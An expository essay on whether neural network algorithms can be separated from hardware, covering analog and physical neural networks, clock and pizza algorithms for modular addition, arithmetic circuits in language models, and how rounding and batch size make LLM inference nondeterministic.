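Digital engineering suppresses such differences through precise fabrication and a lot of energy, which lets the same program run on any copy of the hardware. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that people designed digital computers this way so that the machines would do exactly what they are told. He argues that a computer that learns what to do could do without this precision, using very low-power analog circuits and learning to exploit whatever its own circuits happen to do.

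A digital chip multiplies two numbers by switching many transistors, each at a voltage high enough to keep 0 and 1 distinct. An analog circuit can instead represent an activation as a voltage and a weight as the conductance of a component. The current through the component is then the product of the two, and currents that flow into a shared wire add up. The circuit therefore computes a layer's weighted sums with very little energy, but no two components have exactly the same conductance.

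Training is harder because the standard method, backpropagation, works backwards through a network's equations to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, so it needs a good model of what the hardware did. Hinton's 2022 paper on the "forward-forward" algorithm proposed replacing the backward pass with a second forward pass on different data, which needs no such model. The paper also introduced the term *mortal computation* for a computation whose learned weights suit only one piece of hardware. Such a computation "dies with the hardware", in a phrase quoted by Kleiner (2024) in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*.

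A replacement device can still learn from the old one by mimicking its outputs, a procedure called distillation, which Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful. The new device has to find weights that suit its own circuits, so it copies the old device's behaviour but not its weights. It does not necessarily copy the algorithm either, since a lookup table and a network that compares shapes can give the same answers. Thousands of digital copies of a model, by contrast, can learn from different data and pool the results by averaging their weight changes. This is one reason Hinton thinks large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation. Mortal computation is therefore mainly a proposal for saving energy, and does not describe today's language models.

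### Training a device directly

The laboratory systems closest to mortal computation are *physical neural networks*, in which at least part of the network is an analog system with adjustable settings. In *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* (2022), Wright, Onodera and colleagues trained three such systems, based on a vibrating metal plate, a transistor circuit and laser pulses in a crystal. They describe their approach as "breaking the traditional software–hardware division", because they train a physical process instead of building hardware to carry out operations chosen beforehand.

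Their method, *physics-aware training*, combines the device with a digital model of it:

1. Feed an example and the current parameters into the device.
2. Measure the device's output and compare it with the correct one.
3. Use the digital model to estimate how each parameter affected the error.
4. Adjust the parameters accordingly and repeat with further examples.

The error in step 2 is the device's real error, including its noise and defects. The model only has to give roughly the right direction for each adjustment, which is a much weaker requirement than predicting the output.

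In one experiment, the laser system recognised spoken vowels with 93% accuracy after physics-aware training. Parameters trained entirely in the digital model reached at most about 40% on the real device, even though Wright and colleagues considered the model very accurate. This shows that small modelling errors can greatly reduce accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy would be lost by moving parameters from one device to another.

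The metal plate classified handwritten digits with 87% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the plate's vibrations with an operation that does nothing and trained only the digital rescaling around them, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. So most of the computation took place in the plate.

Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, distinguish devices like the plate from "isomorphic" ones, which reproduce the operations of an ordinary network one by one. The analog circuit with voltages and conductances would be isomorphic. In their review, published in *Nature* in September 2025, they described the whole field as still confined to small-scale laboratory demonstrations.

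Isomorphic hardware has transfer problems too. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) notes that putting a software-trained network onto analog hardware is "not a lossless operation". Converting signals to digital form between layers can take more energy than the analog computation, so designers would like to keep activations analog until the final output. But then the network has to tolerate noise and device variations across many layers.

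### Moving parameters to another device

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, measured how fragile ordinary training can be. They used a chip with 16 tiny ring-shaped light guides, where an electric current sets each ring's weight by heating it. They measured how weight varied with current in one ring and assumed the same relation held for all 16. A network trained on this assumption should have classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly, but on the chip it got 80% right. When the chip's temperature varied between 21°C and 23°C, accuracy fell as low as 7%.

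Their remedy, *sharpness-aware training*, looks for parameters whose error stays low when they change slightly. It finds the small change in the parameters that would increase the error most, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error with that change applied. Ordinary training may instead settle on parameters for which a small manufacturing difference raises the error sharply. Xu and colleagues also simulated moving parameters from one optical chip to others with different manufacturing errors.

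*Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks* (Bashir, Behera and colleagues, 2026) explains why a perfect fit to one chip can increase the error on another. If chip A's manufacturing errors shift an output by a, and training adds a correction of −a, the output on chip A becomes exact. Chip B has its own error, b, so with A's correction its total error is b − a. If a and b are independent, average zero and have the same variance σ², the mean squared error on chip B is 2σ² with the correction and σ² without it.

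In general, the controls may be able to cancel only a fraction f of the average loss L that manufacturing errors cause. The averages are then approximately

loss on the training chip = (1 − f)L
loss on another chip = (1 + f)L

so whatever training gains on one chip, it loses on the next. This holds for small errors. In the simulations, the gap between the two losses was 97% of the predicted size at moderate variation and 72% at the largest variation they tested.

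Bashir and colleagues avoid the problem by training on many simulated chips, drawing new ones at every step and minimising the average loss. Thompson planned something similar in 1997, which would have tested each candidate circuit on about ten real chips at different temperatures. *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework* (2026) applies the idea by training one shared output layer on measurements from several real devices.

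| Test | Type of evidence | Accuracy with comparison method | Accuracy with robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring chip, 21°C to 23°C (Xu and colleagues) | Measured | As low as 7% | Near 97% |
| Optical system with one part rotated by 1° (Xu and colleagues) | Measured | 43% | 98% |
| Optical chip's parameters on other chips (Xu and colleagues) | Simulated | 58.6% | 95.2% |
| Banknote classifier on other chips, largest variation (Bashir and colleagues) | Simulated | 67.9% | 93.7% |

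Poor portability thus seems to result largely from how people train these devices, though the evidence is weaker because both tests on other chips were simulations. Robust training also has limits. Bashir and colleagues found that every method failed badly on two of the quantum tasks at the largest variation. Some devices may also need different arrangements. *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* (2026) reports that two devices of the same kind worked best with different assignments of inputs to their electrodes.

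The best counterexample to the idea that analog parameters can't be copied is an experiment in *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters*. Xi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran one set of trained parameters, without adjustment, on three different devices. One used laser light in a crystal, one an electronic mixer, and one sound waves on the surface of a chip. The devices sorted pictures of clothing and bags into four classes with accuracies of 97.6%, 98.4% and 98.2%.

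All three devices in effect multiply waves. Multiplying two waves produces a new wave at the sum of their frequencies, its strength proportional to the product of their strengths. Xi and colleagues encoded the inputs and the weights as the strengths of different frequencies in one signal, so the device did the multiplication and the weights did not have to be stored in it. The scheme works only where the devices follow the shared equation closely. In calculations for the optical version, driving the first layer's modulator much harder reduced accuracy from 98.4% to 55.4%. The scheme is portable because it relies on behavior the devices share, unlike Thompson's search and Hinton's proposal, which exploit the peculiarities of each device.

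### What a failed copy shows about the algorithm

*Mortal Computation* (2023), which develops Hinton's idea into a theory of biological and artificial intelligence, describes information processing as inseparable from the material that carries it out. "Inseparable" may mean that nobody can copy the parameters to another device, that nobody can state an algorithm for what the device does, or that any such algorithm must include physical quantities such as charge or temperature. Nearly all the experiments are about copying parameters, so they are weaker evidence about algorithms than one might expect.

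In the ring chip, for example, the parameters are electric currents, and the same currents produce different weights in different rings. But the rings compute ordinary weighted sums, so an engineer who measured each ring separately could choose different currents for a second chip that give the same weights, and both chips would then run the same algorithm. Conversely, companies copy the weights of language models to several makes of chip, yet nobody can state most of the algorithms those models use.

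Copying a classifier's parameters to another chip can preserve most of its answers without preserving the computation. In the banknote simulations, the match between the optical transformation on a new chip and the intended one fell from about 99% to between 27% and 37% as manufacturing variation increased. The classifier still kept most of its accuracy, because many banknotes were far enough from the boundary between the classes to be classified correctly anyway.

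Thompson's circuit is a better test of whether an algorithm can be stated, and researchers who later probed it worked out most of its procedure. Whenever the input is high, the circuit quickly settles into a fixed state, and they detected no activity until the input dropped. One part then oscillates in a pattern that depends on how long the input was high. The other parts turn this pattern into a steady output and hold it until the next pulse. The unconnected cells lie along the paths of these signals and fine-tune their delays. The researchers couldn't find out what stores the length of the pulse, although they guessed that a stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

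So the computation can be described as an algorithm of sorts: record how long the input was high, compare the record with a threshold, and hold the answer. This algorithm has a named intermediate quantity, doesn't mention capacitance, and could run on a laptop. But it doesn't explain why the threshold moves when the chip warms up, and predicting that requires adding temperature as a variable. Causal abstraction permits this, because the higher-level model can include physical variables. Whether the algorithm must mention physical quantities therefore depends partly on the conditions it has to cover. The same question applies to some digital systems, such as linear networks that exploit the rounding of tiny numbers to zero and models trained on randomly faulty hardware.

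A defender of mortal computation could answer that some devices do things no algorithm captures. Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton. A mortal computation could be an ordinary one that an outside programmer doesn't fully know, or it could be one that goes beyond a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The experiments and Hinton's argument about energy require only the first, more modest reading. Wright and colleagues even describe the plate's vibrations as convolutions, a standard operation in digital networks, though the description is approximate.

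The stronger objection is that an algorithm can be hard to test without knowing the hardware. The algorithm for Thompson's circuit has a variable for the length of the pulse, but nobody can set that variable directly without knowing what stores it. Routing internal signals out of the chip to measure them sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working. Analog networks that never digitise their activations could be similarly hard to test, since an experimenter would have no stored numbers to read and swap. For a device like the metal plate, the only available description may be its equations of motion and the values of its trained parameters. Someone could use these to simulate the plate, but they would not be a shorter description of how it recognises a digit.

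## Whether there is a compact algorithm to find, and whether networks share it

Describing a network's algorithm apart from its implementation is worthwhile only if the description is much shorter than the network's weights. A trained network may not have an algorithm that short, because training rewards correct outputs and doesn't require a procedure that people can state.

### The sceptical view

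In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that the compact description of a network is the recipe for making it, which consists mainly of an architecture, a measure of error and a learning rule. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, that network has millions of weights, and its builders can't say how it tells a cat from a dog.

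Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on how far a task can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similar set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording think any small set would leave out many rules that would still improve play considerably. Recognising objects may be more like Go than like tic-tac-toe. No general principle implies that clowns often hold balloons, so a network has to store that fact in order to use it. Engineers can shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but not readily below about 100,000 parameters, and the small versions are no easier to understand.

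Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description, like the temperature and pressure of a gas, which predict its behaviour without tracking each atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and shaped by a lifetime of experience. They allow that someone may yet find a suitable language for describing trained networks.

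This is a good reason to expect no short account of everything a language model knows. It is a weaker argument against a short description of the model's algorithm, because a short procedure can use a long table, just as a simple program can look up words in an enormous dictionary. The recipe is also a poor substitute for the algorithm, since networks made by nearly the same recipe can apparently reach the same answers in different ways. The best-known example involves a task simple enough to work through by hand.

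### Two ways to add on a circle

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Many experiments use p = 59, which gives 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, few enough for a network to store a table of answers.

Early in training, networks often seem to memorise answers, as a lookup table would. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to answer new ones correctly. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time. This suggests that a shorter procedure has replaced the table, but doesn't identify the procedure.

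The main clue is geometric. As *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes, study after study has found that networks trained on this task arrange the numbers in a circle. They represent the number a roughly as the point

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p

and k is a whole number, the circle's frequency. With k = 1 the numbers go round in order, like hours on a clock face. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described a network that used the circle as follows, a method now known as the *clock* algorithm:

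1. Place a and b on the circle, at the angles wa and wb.
2. Add the angles. This requires multiplying coordinates, because cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), with a similar formula for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) and choose the highest.

For 10 + 3 with p = 12, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

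Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that seemed to do something else. Their *pizza* algorithm works inside the circle:

1. Place a and b on the circle, as before.
2. Take the midpoint between the two points.
3. Double the midpoint's angle, keeping its distance from the centre.
4. Give each c the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)) and choose the highest.

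The midpoint for 10 and 3 is about (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling this gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. In general, the midpoint lies either at half the sum of the two angles or directly opposite, and doubling either angle gives the same result. The network needs only absolute values for this, which ReLU units compute easily, while the clock algorithm requires multiplying one input by the other.

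On a given circle, both algorithms give the highest score to the same answer, unless the midpoint is exactly at the centre, but the size of that score can differ. For example, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both give 1. The clock scores that answer 1 in both cases, while the pizza scores it 0.97 for 6 + 7 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because numbers that are far apart on the circle have a midpoint near the centre. The pizza can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 on this circle, because the numbers in each pair are exactly opposite and their midpoint is the centre. Networks solve this by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

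Zhong and colleagues tested these predictions on two small transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention. They measured how strongly the correct answer's score depended on a − b, with lower values meaning stronger dependence. The value was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

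Changing the network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it sharply from one algorithm to the other, even with the same training data. Someone who knew only the outline of the training setup could not have predicted which algorithm would result. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the pizza algorithm's doubling step by listing the layer's outputs for every possible input, but did not explain how the layer doubles an angle.

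### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one procedure. This procedure resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Dividing by 7 leaves 3 for the numbers 3, 10, 17 and so on, dividing by 13 leaves 10 for 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

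A unit whose response rises and falls like a wave can narrow down the answer in a similar way. If there are 66 numbers, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the unit responds most strongly to numbers with a particular remainder after division by 6. If there are 67, the wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers, and the numbers that excite the unit fit the pattern only roughly. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. A network combines several frequencies f by adding up, for each possible answer c, the terms

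cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

where n is how many numbers there are. Every term equals 1 for the right answer, while for wrong answers the terms partly cancel.

This takes few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that for n = 59, four random frequencies are enough to give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score. For n = 59,000, nine are enough.

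The template is general, but it makes predictions that a lookup table would not satisfy, even though the table would give the right answers. In transformers and simpler networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n, as predicted. Networks trained with n = 66 tended to use frequencies that give exact remainders. In the simpler networks, the researchers could replace every unit with a fitted wave and keep 100% accuracy. The exception is networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of their inputs, which use many more frequencies, about n/2. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding either a layer or a learned representation reduces the number so much.

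In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, several of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. For a single frequency, the inputs to the first layer of ReLU units formed the same flat disc in both, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Adding two points on a circle produces such a disc, so both networks appeared to use the pizza algorithm. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, the researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

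Another type of network received the two numbers side by side instead of added together. It kept a separate angle for each number, so its activations formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place this network in the same family too, because adding the two circles flattens the torus into the disc.

The first paper claims that different circuits can follow one template, while the second claims that the circuits are nearly the same. The second claim is harder to reconcile with the difference in scores that Zhong and colleagues measured, and it covers only modular addition.

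### The same algorithm at which level?

McCracken and colleagues attribute much of the earlier disagreement to researchers comparing networks at different levels of abstraction. Earlier researchers used "algorithm" to mean what a circuit does with one frequency, whereas McCracken and colleagues use it to mean the whole network's strategy. They compare this to breadth-first search of a graph, which is the same abstract procedure whether the program stores its data in a queue or a linked list.

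| Level of detail | Do the clock and the pizza match? |
|---|---|
| Input and output | Yes, and a lookup table matches them too |
| Several frequencies narrow down the answer | Yes |
| Steps carried out for one frequency | No, one adds angles and the other doubles a midpoint's angle |
| Individual weights | No, and two separately trained pizza networks don't match either |

The right row depends on what one wants to predict. The template is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network needs. Predicting which sums a network will get wrong after all but one of its circles are damaged requires the third row, because only the pizza algorithm fails on numbers that are far apart.

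### Arithmetic in language models

Networks trained only on modular addition may be unusually tidy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four general language models, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for the models to do simple arithmetic. Most of these neurons followed a crude rule. For example, one responded to subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. No single neuron computed 226 − 68, but many small contributions together gave the correct answer, 158, the highest score.

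Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both memorisation and a proper algorithm. In Llama 3 8B, they assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy on the problems that type applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other problems. In a Pythia model, the heuristics built up gradually during training, with no sign of the sudden change seen in grokking.

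This is strong evidence that these models don't add column by column as a child does, but it is less clear that they have no algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose which types of rule to look for, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might behave differently. Combining partial clues, such as whether a number is even and what range the answer falls in, also looks rather like the template for modular addition. A collection of heuristics at the level of single neurons may have a shorter description at the level of groups of neurons.

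Later work has found such groups. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the clock algorithm, and support this with interventions. The most detailed case is in Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which studies questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, although it represents the months in a circle and might be expected to move six steps round it.

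The evidence comes from distributed alignment search, which looks for a rotation that makes activations match an algorithm's variables. In one experiment, Feucht and colleagues took the activations that represented the sum in "6+8=" and put them into the run for a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Conversely, activations from "six months after August" made the model complete an ordinary sum with 14. Even when the model gave the wrong month, as for twenty months after October, the activations contained the correct sum in 63% of interventions. These errors therefore often came from converting the sum to a month rather than from the addition.

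They traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The same 28 also handled weekdays, hours and plain sums. They fall into clusters that track the sum with waves of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) observes that "the addition circuit" is therefore several parallel computations, each ambiguous alone. A wave of period 10, for example, has the same value at 14 and 24, but one of period 100 does not. The interventions sometimes produced 114 instead of 14, which makes sense because all six periods divide 100, so every cluster represents the two numbers identically.

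The 28 neurons are a much shorter description than thousands of separate heuristics, but the comparison is not quite fair. Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations on numbers up to about 1,000, while Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, with numbers up to 100. The 28 neurons also don't include the parts of the model that process the question or convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues steered the model by changing the waves directly, they had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, which they take to mean that the waves alone may not fully control the answer.

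Longer numbers may also require a different algorithm. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, compared 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2-2b, from one digit plus one digit to eight plus eight. Different attention heads mattered for numbers of equal length, for problems where one number had a single digit, and for the remaining problems. They read this as a change of algorithm. But they tested only attention heads, while Feucht and colleagues found the addition in the neurons of another type of layer. The heads that fetch the digits could change while the arithmetic stays the same. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) suggests variables to check. It analyses the addition of several numbers in terms of each column's sum, the carry into it and the digit to write down. In 47 + 38 + 29, the units column has a sum of 24, so the digit is 4 and the carry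 into the tens column is 2. If the same activations held the carry in short and long problems, that would be better evidence of a single algorithm than an overlap between attention heads.

### Comparing networks before interpreting them

Researchers usually need to work out two networks' algorithms before they can compare them. Alan Sun, who also worked on the Gemma study, and Mariya Toneva try to avoid this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They use "interpretation" for an algorithm stated at a fixed level of detail, and count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list all the implementations, their method samples a few:

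1. Find parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and change them to produce variants with the same interpretation.
2. Measure the distance between two networks by how badly a linear map converts the activations of each into those of the other.
3. Check whether the first network is closer to its own variant than to the second network, then swap the networks' roles and repeat.

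If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. The score, called *congruity*, is 1 in that case and 0 if a network's own variant is always closer. If its own variant is closer in 150 of 200 comparisons, congruity is 0.5.

They first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first, and one of these then checked whether odd and even numbers alternated. The other two used counting, and one of these replaced each number with how many others were smaller and looked for repeats. For each algorithm they produced 100 transformers of various sizes, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group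 but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. So congruity seems to measure degrees of similarity, which is appropriate because whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the level of detail.

Sun and Toneva next tested pretrained language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion weights on indirect object identification, the task of working out who receives something in a sentence. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this pattern holds up, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to Pythia-2.8B. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

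The result for language models is weaker evidence than the one for hand-built algorithms. Models in one family share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The experiment with hand-built algorithms varied the architecture, but its networks had learned to imitate those algorithms' internal workings, so some similarity was built in.

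Sun and Toneva also used the method to compare tasks within GPT-2. Predicting the next word in general had a congruity of 0.48 with identifying parts of speech. Congruity was significantly higher for predicting closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, but not for predicting prepositions or articles.

They support the method with two theorems. Roughly, if small changes to a circuit cause only small changes in its activations, then networks with very different activations can't have nearly equivalent interpretations. Conversely, networks with similar activations have similar interpretations, but only if the implementations of each interpretation don't vary much. The second theorem therefore guarantees little for a vague interpretation, which has very diverse implementations.

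### Why no algorithm is free of a level

Sun and Toneva reject the idea, often implicit in how people talk, that an algorithm is the same thing at every level of description, because it would make any two networks with the same outputs count as running the same algorithm. If two networks match whenever their descriptions agree at some level, one can choose the coarsest level, where each algorithm has the single step "compute the answer". The lookup table and the pair-checking network would then run the same algorithm.

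Requiring more detail helps only if the amount is also specified. Given two networks with the same outputs, one can construct a third that runs both side by side and averages their answers. Each original correctly describes part of the third. If each network has even one unused component, a reversible recoding can pack all of each network's other variables into the other's unused component. A similar trick makes any algorithm fit a network when the alignment map is unrestricted.

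In the congruity method, the researcher sets the level by deciding which changes to a network count as harmless. For example, the clock and the pizza should count as different algorithms if harmless changes must preserve how a network combines a and b on each circle, but as the same algorithm if those changes need only preserve how the frequencies narrow down the answer.

### What would settle it for large models

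Lillicrap and Kording's comparison of tic-tac-toe and Go suggests a test. Researchers could rank the parts of a proposed algorithm by importance, replace everything else in the model with average activations, and plot accuracy against the number of parts they keep. If a few parts recover nearly all of the model's accuracy, a compact algorithm exists for that task. If accuracy keeps rising slowly as they add thousands more, the sceptics are right about that task. Nikankin and colleagues plotted such a curve for neurons, but researchers should also plot one for larger units such as the clusters, whose descriptions could be much shorter. The answer will probably differ between tasks, with arithmetic closer to tic-tac-toe and general knowledge closer to Go.

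A compact algorithm should also keep working outside the range in which researchers found it. Feucht and colleagues' swaps between months and sums are a good template for testing this. Similar swaps between two-digit and eight-digit problems would show whether the model uses the same variables in both, which comparing attention heads can't show.

To find out whether large models share algorithms, researchers need to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the model family. They could train networks with the same architecture and data to use different algorithms, and networks with different architectures to use the same one, without forcing their activations to match. Congruity should then be higher between networks that share an algorithm than between networks that share only a model family. Before running the comparison, researchers would have to state which differences count,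 because otherwise a high score could mean only that the level of description they chose was too coarse to distinguish the networks.

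## Whether rounding and the order of operations change the algorithm

Testing a proposed algorithm on a network requires running the network on a real machine, which rounds its results and adds numbers in a particular order. Usually this shifts the outputs slightly without changing the answer, but sometimes a small shift grows until the answer changes. In one experiment, a network learned to use rounding as part of its computation. Only that last case clearly changes the algorithm, but an answer that varies with the machine is also a problem, because it is unclear which output the algorithm has to explain.

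### Deviations that leave the answer alone

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran trained image classifiers on 75 hardware platforms. Given the same weights and image, the platforms returned up to 26 different lists of class probabilities. The differences rarely changed which class came first, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed them.

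On ordinary processors, the main cause of the differences was how many numbers the chip handles in one instruction, which determines how it groups the additions in a sum. On graphics processors, it was the choice of method for convolution, the operation that slides a small filter over an image. The software timed several methods just before the first run and kept the fastest. The methods agree in exact arithmetic but round differently, and a chance delay could change which one was fastest. One graphics processor gave four different results in 33 runs on the same input.

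The researchers also tracked the deviations through the layers of one network. Convolutions tended to introduce new deviations, while ReLU units tended to shrink existing ones, probably because ReLUs discard negative values. At one layer, some of the differences between platforms cancelled out.

Something similar seems to happen in language models when engineers store the weights with fewer digits. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compares trained models with randomly initialised ones and finds that rounding errors grow slowly from layer to layer, largely because of the trained weights. A network's tolerance of small errors is therefore partly learned, and another network in the same number format might not have it.

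### Deviations that grow until the answer changes

Small deviations matter when a network is close to producing a different answer, which happens far more often with a language model than with an image classifier. A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A long answer can contain thousands of tokens, and changing one affects everything after it.

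Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on four models, including two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The models always chose the most probable token, which should make the output fully predictable. The researchers compared 32-bit arithmetic with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits instead of 24, across 12 settings that differed only in the type of graphics processor, the number of processors (two or four) and the batch size. The table shows how much the results on AIME, a set of 30 competition maths problems, varied across the settings.

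| Model | Accuracy in bfloat16 (standard deviation) | Answer length in bfloat16 (standard deviation) | Either one in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 9,349 tokens | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 211 tokens | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 119 tokens | 0 |

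The paper's abstract summarises this as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. These figures are standard deviations, so the full range was wider. If 12 settings have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must differ by at least 17 points, which means at least six of the test's 30 problems.

The answers diverge where two tokens are nearly tied in probability. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setting, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the word changed and the answers diverged from there. On a second set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the first model's answers diverged in bfloat16, but only 2.2% did in 32-bit arithmetic.

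A model that gives different answers on different machines may still be running the same algorithm. Yuan and colleagues also let the models pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. When they averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the first model's accuracy hardly depended on the machine. Its standard deviation across six settings was 0.37 points in bfloat16 and 0.74 in 32-bit arithmetic. Since accuracy varied more in the more precise format, most of the variation probably came from random sampling. Rounding therefore seems to affect which of several possible answers the model gives on a particular attempt, but to have little effect on how often it is right. This is consistent with every machine running the same procedure and rounding deciding between tokens with nearly equal probabilities, although two different procedures could also be equally accurate.

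In a summary for general readers, Yuan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are "also properties of the box the model runs on". This is a fair description of a score from a single run, but their results suggest it applies much less to an average over many runs.

### Why the order of additions changes

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel threads, the many small tasks that a graphics processor runs at once. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this common explanation. A graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data returns the same bits each time, and a language model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first. Schlögl and colleagues had also ruled out such races in their experiments.

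Thinking Machines attributes this variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. When there are many requests, each of the processor's cores can carry out whole sums alone. When there are few, the software keeps the cores busy by splitting each long sum among them and then adding the partial results. The order of additions in one user's request therefore depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control.

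To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which the model wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" 992 times and in "New York City" eight times. The company then wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

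Others soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such kernels to SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it uses them in both training and serving. Kernels alone may not be enough, because the server's other software determines which tokens and stored results they receive. *Vosti* (2026) therefore argues that the whole system has to be deterministic. *LLM-42* (2026) considers batch invariance stricter than necessary, since a request is reproducible as long as the additions for each position in its text happen in the same order every time.

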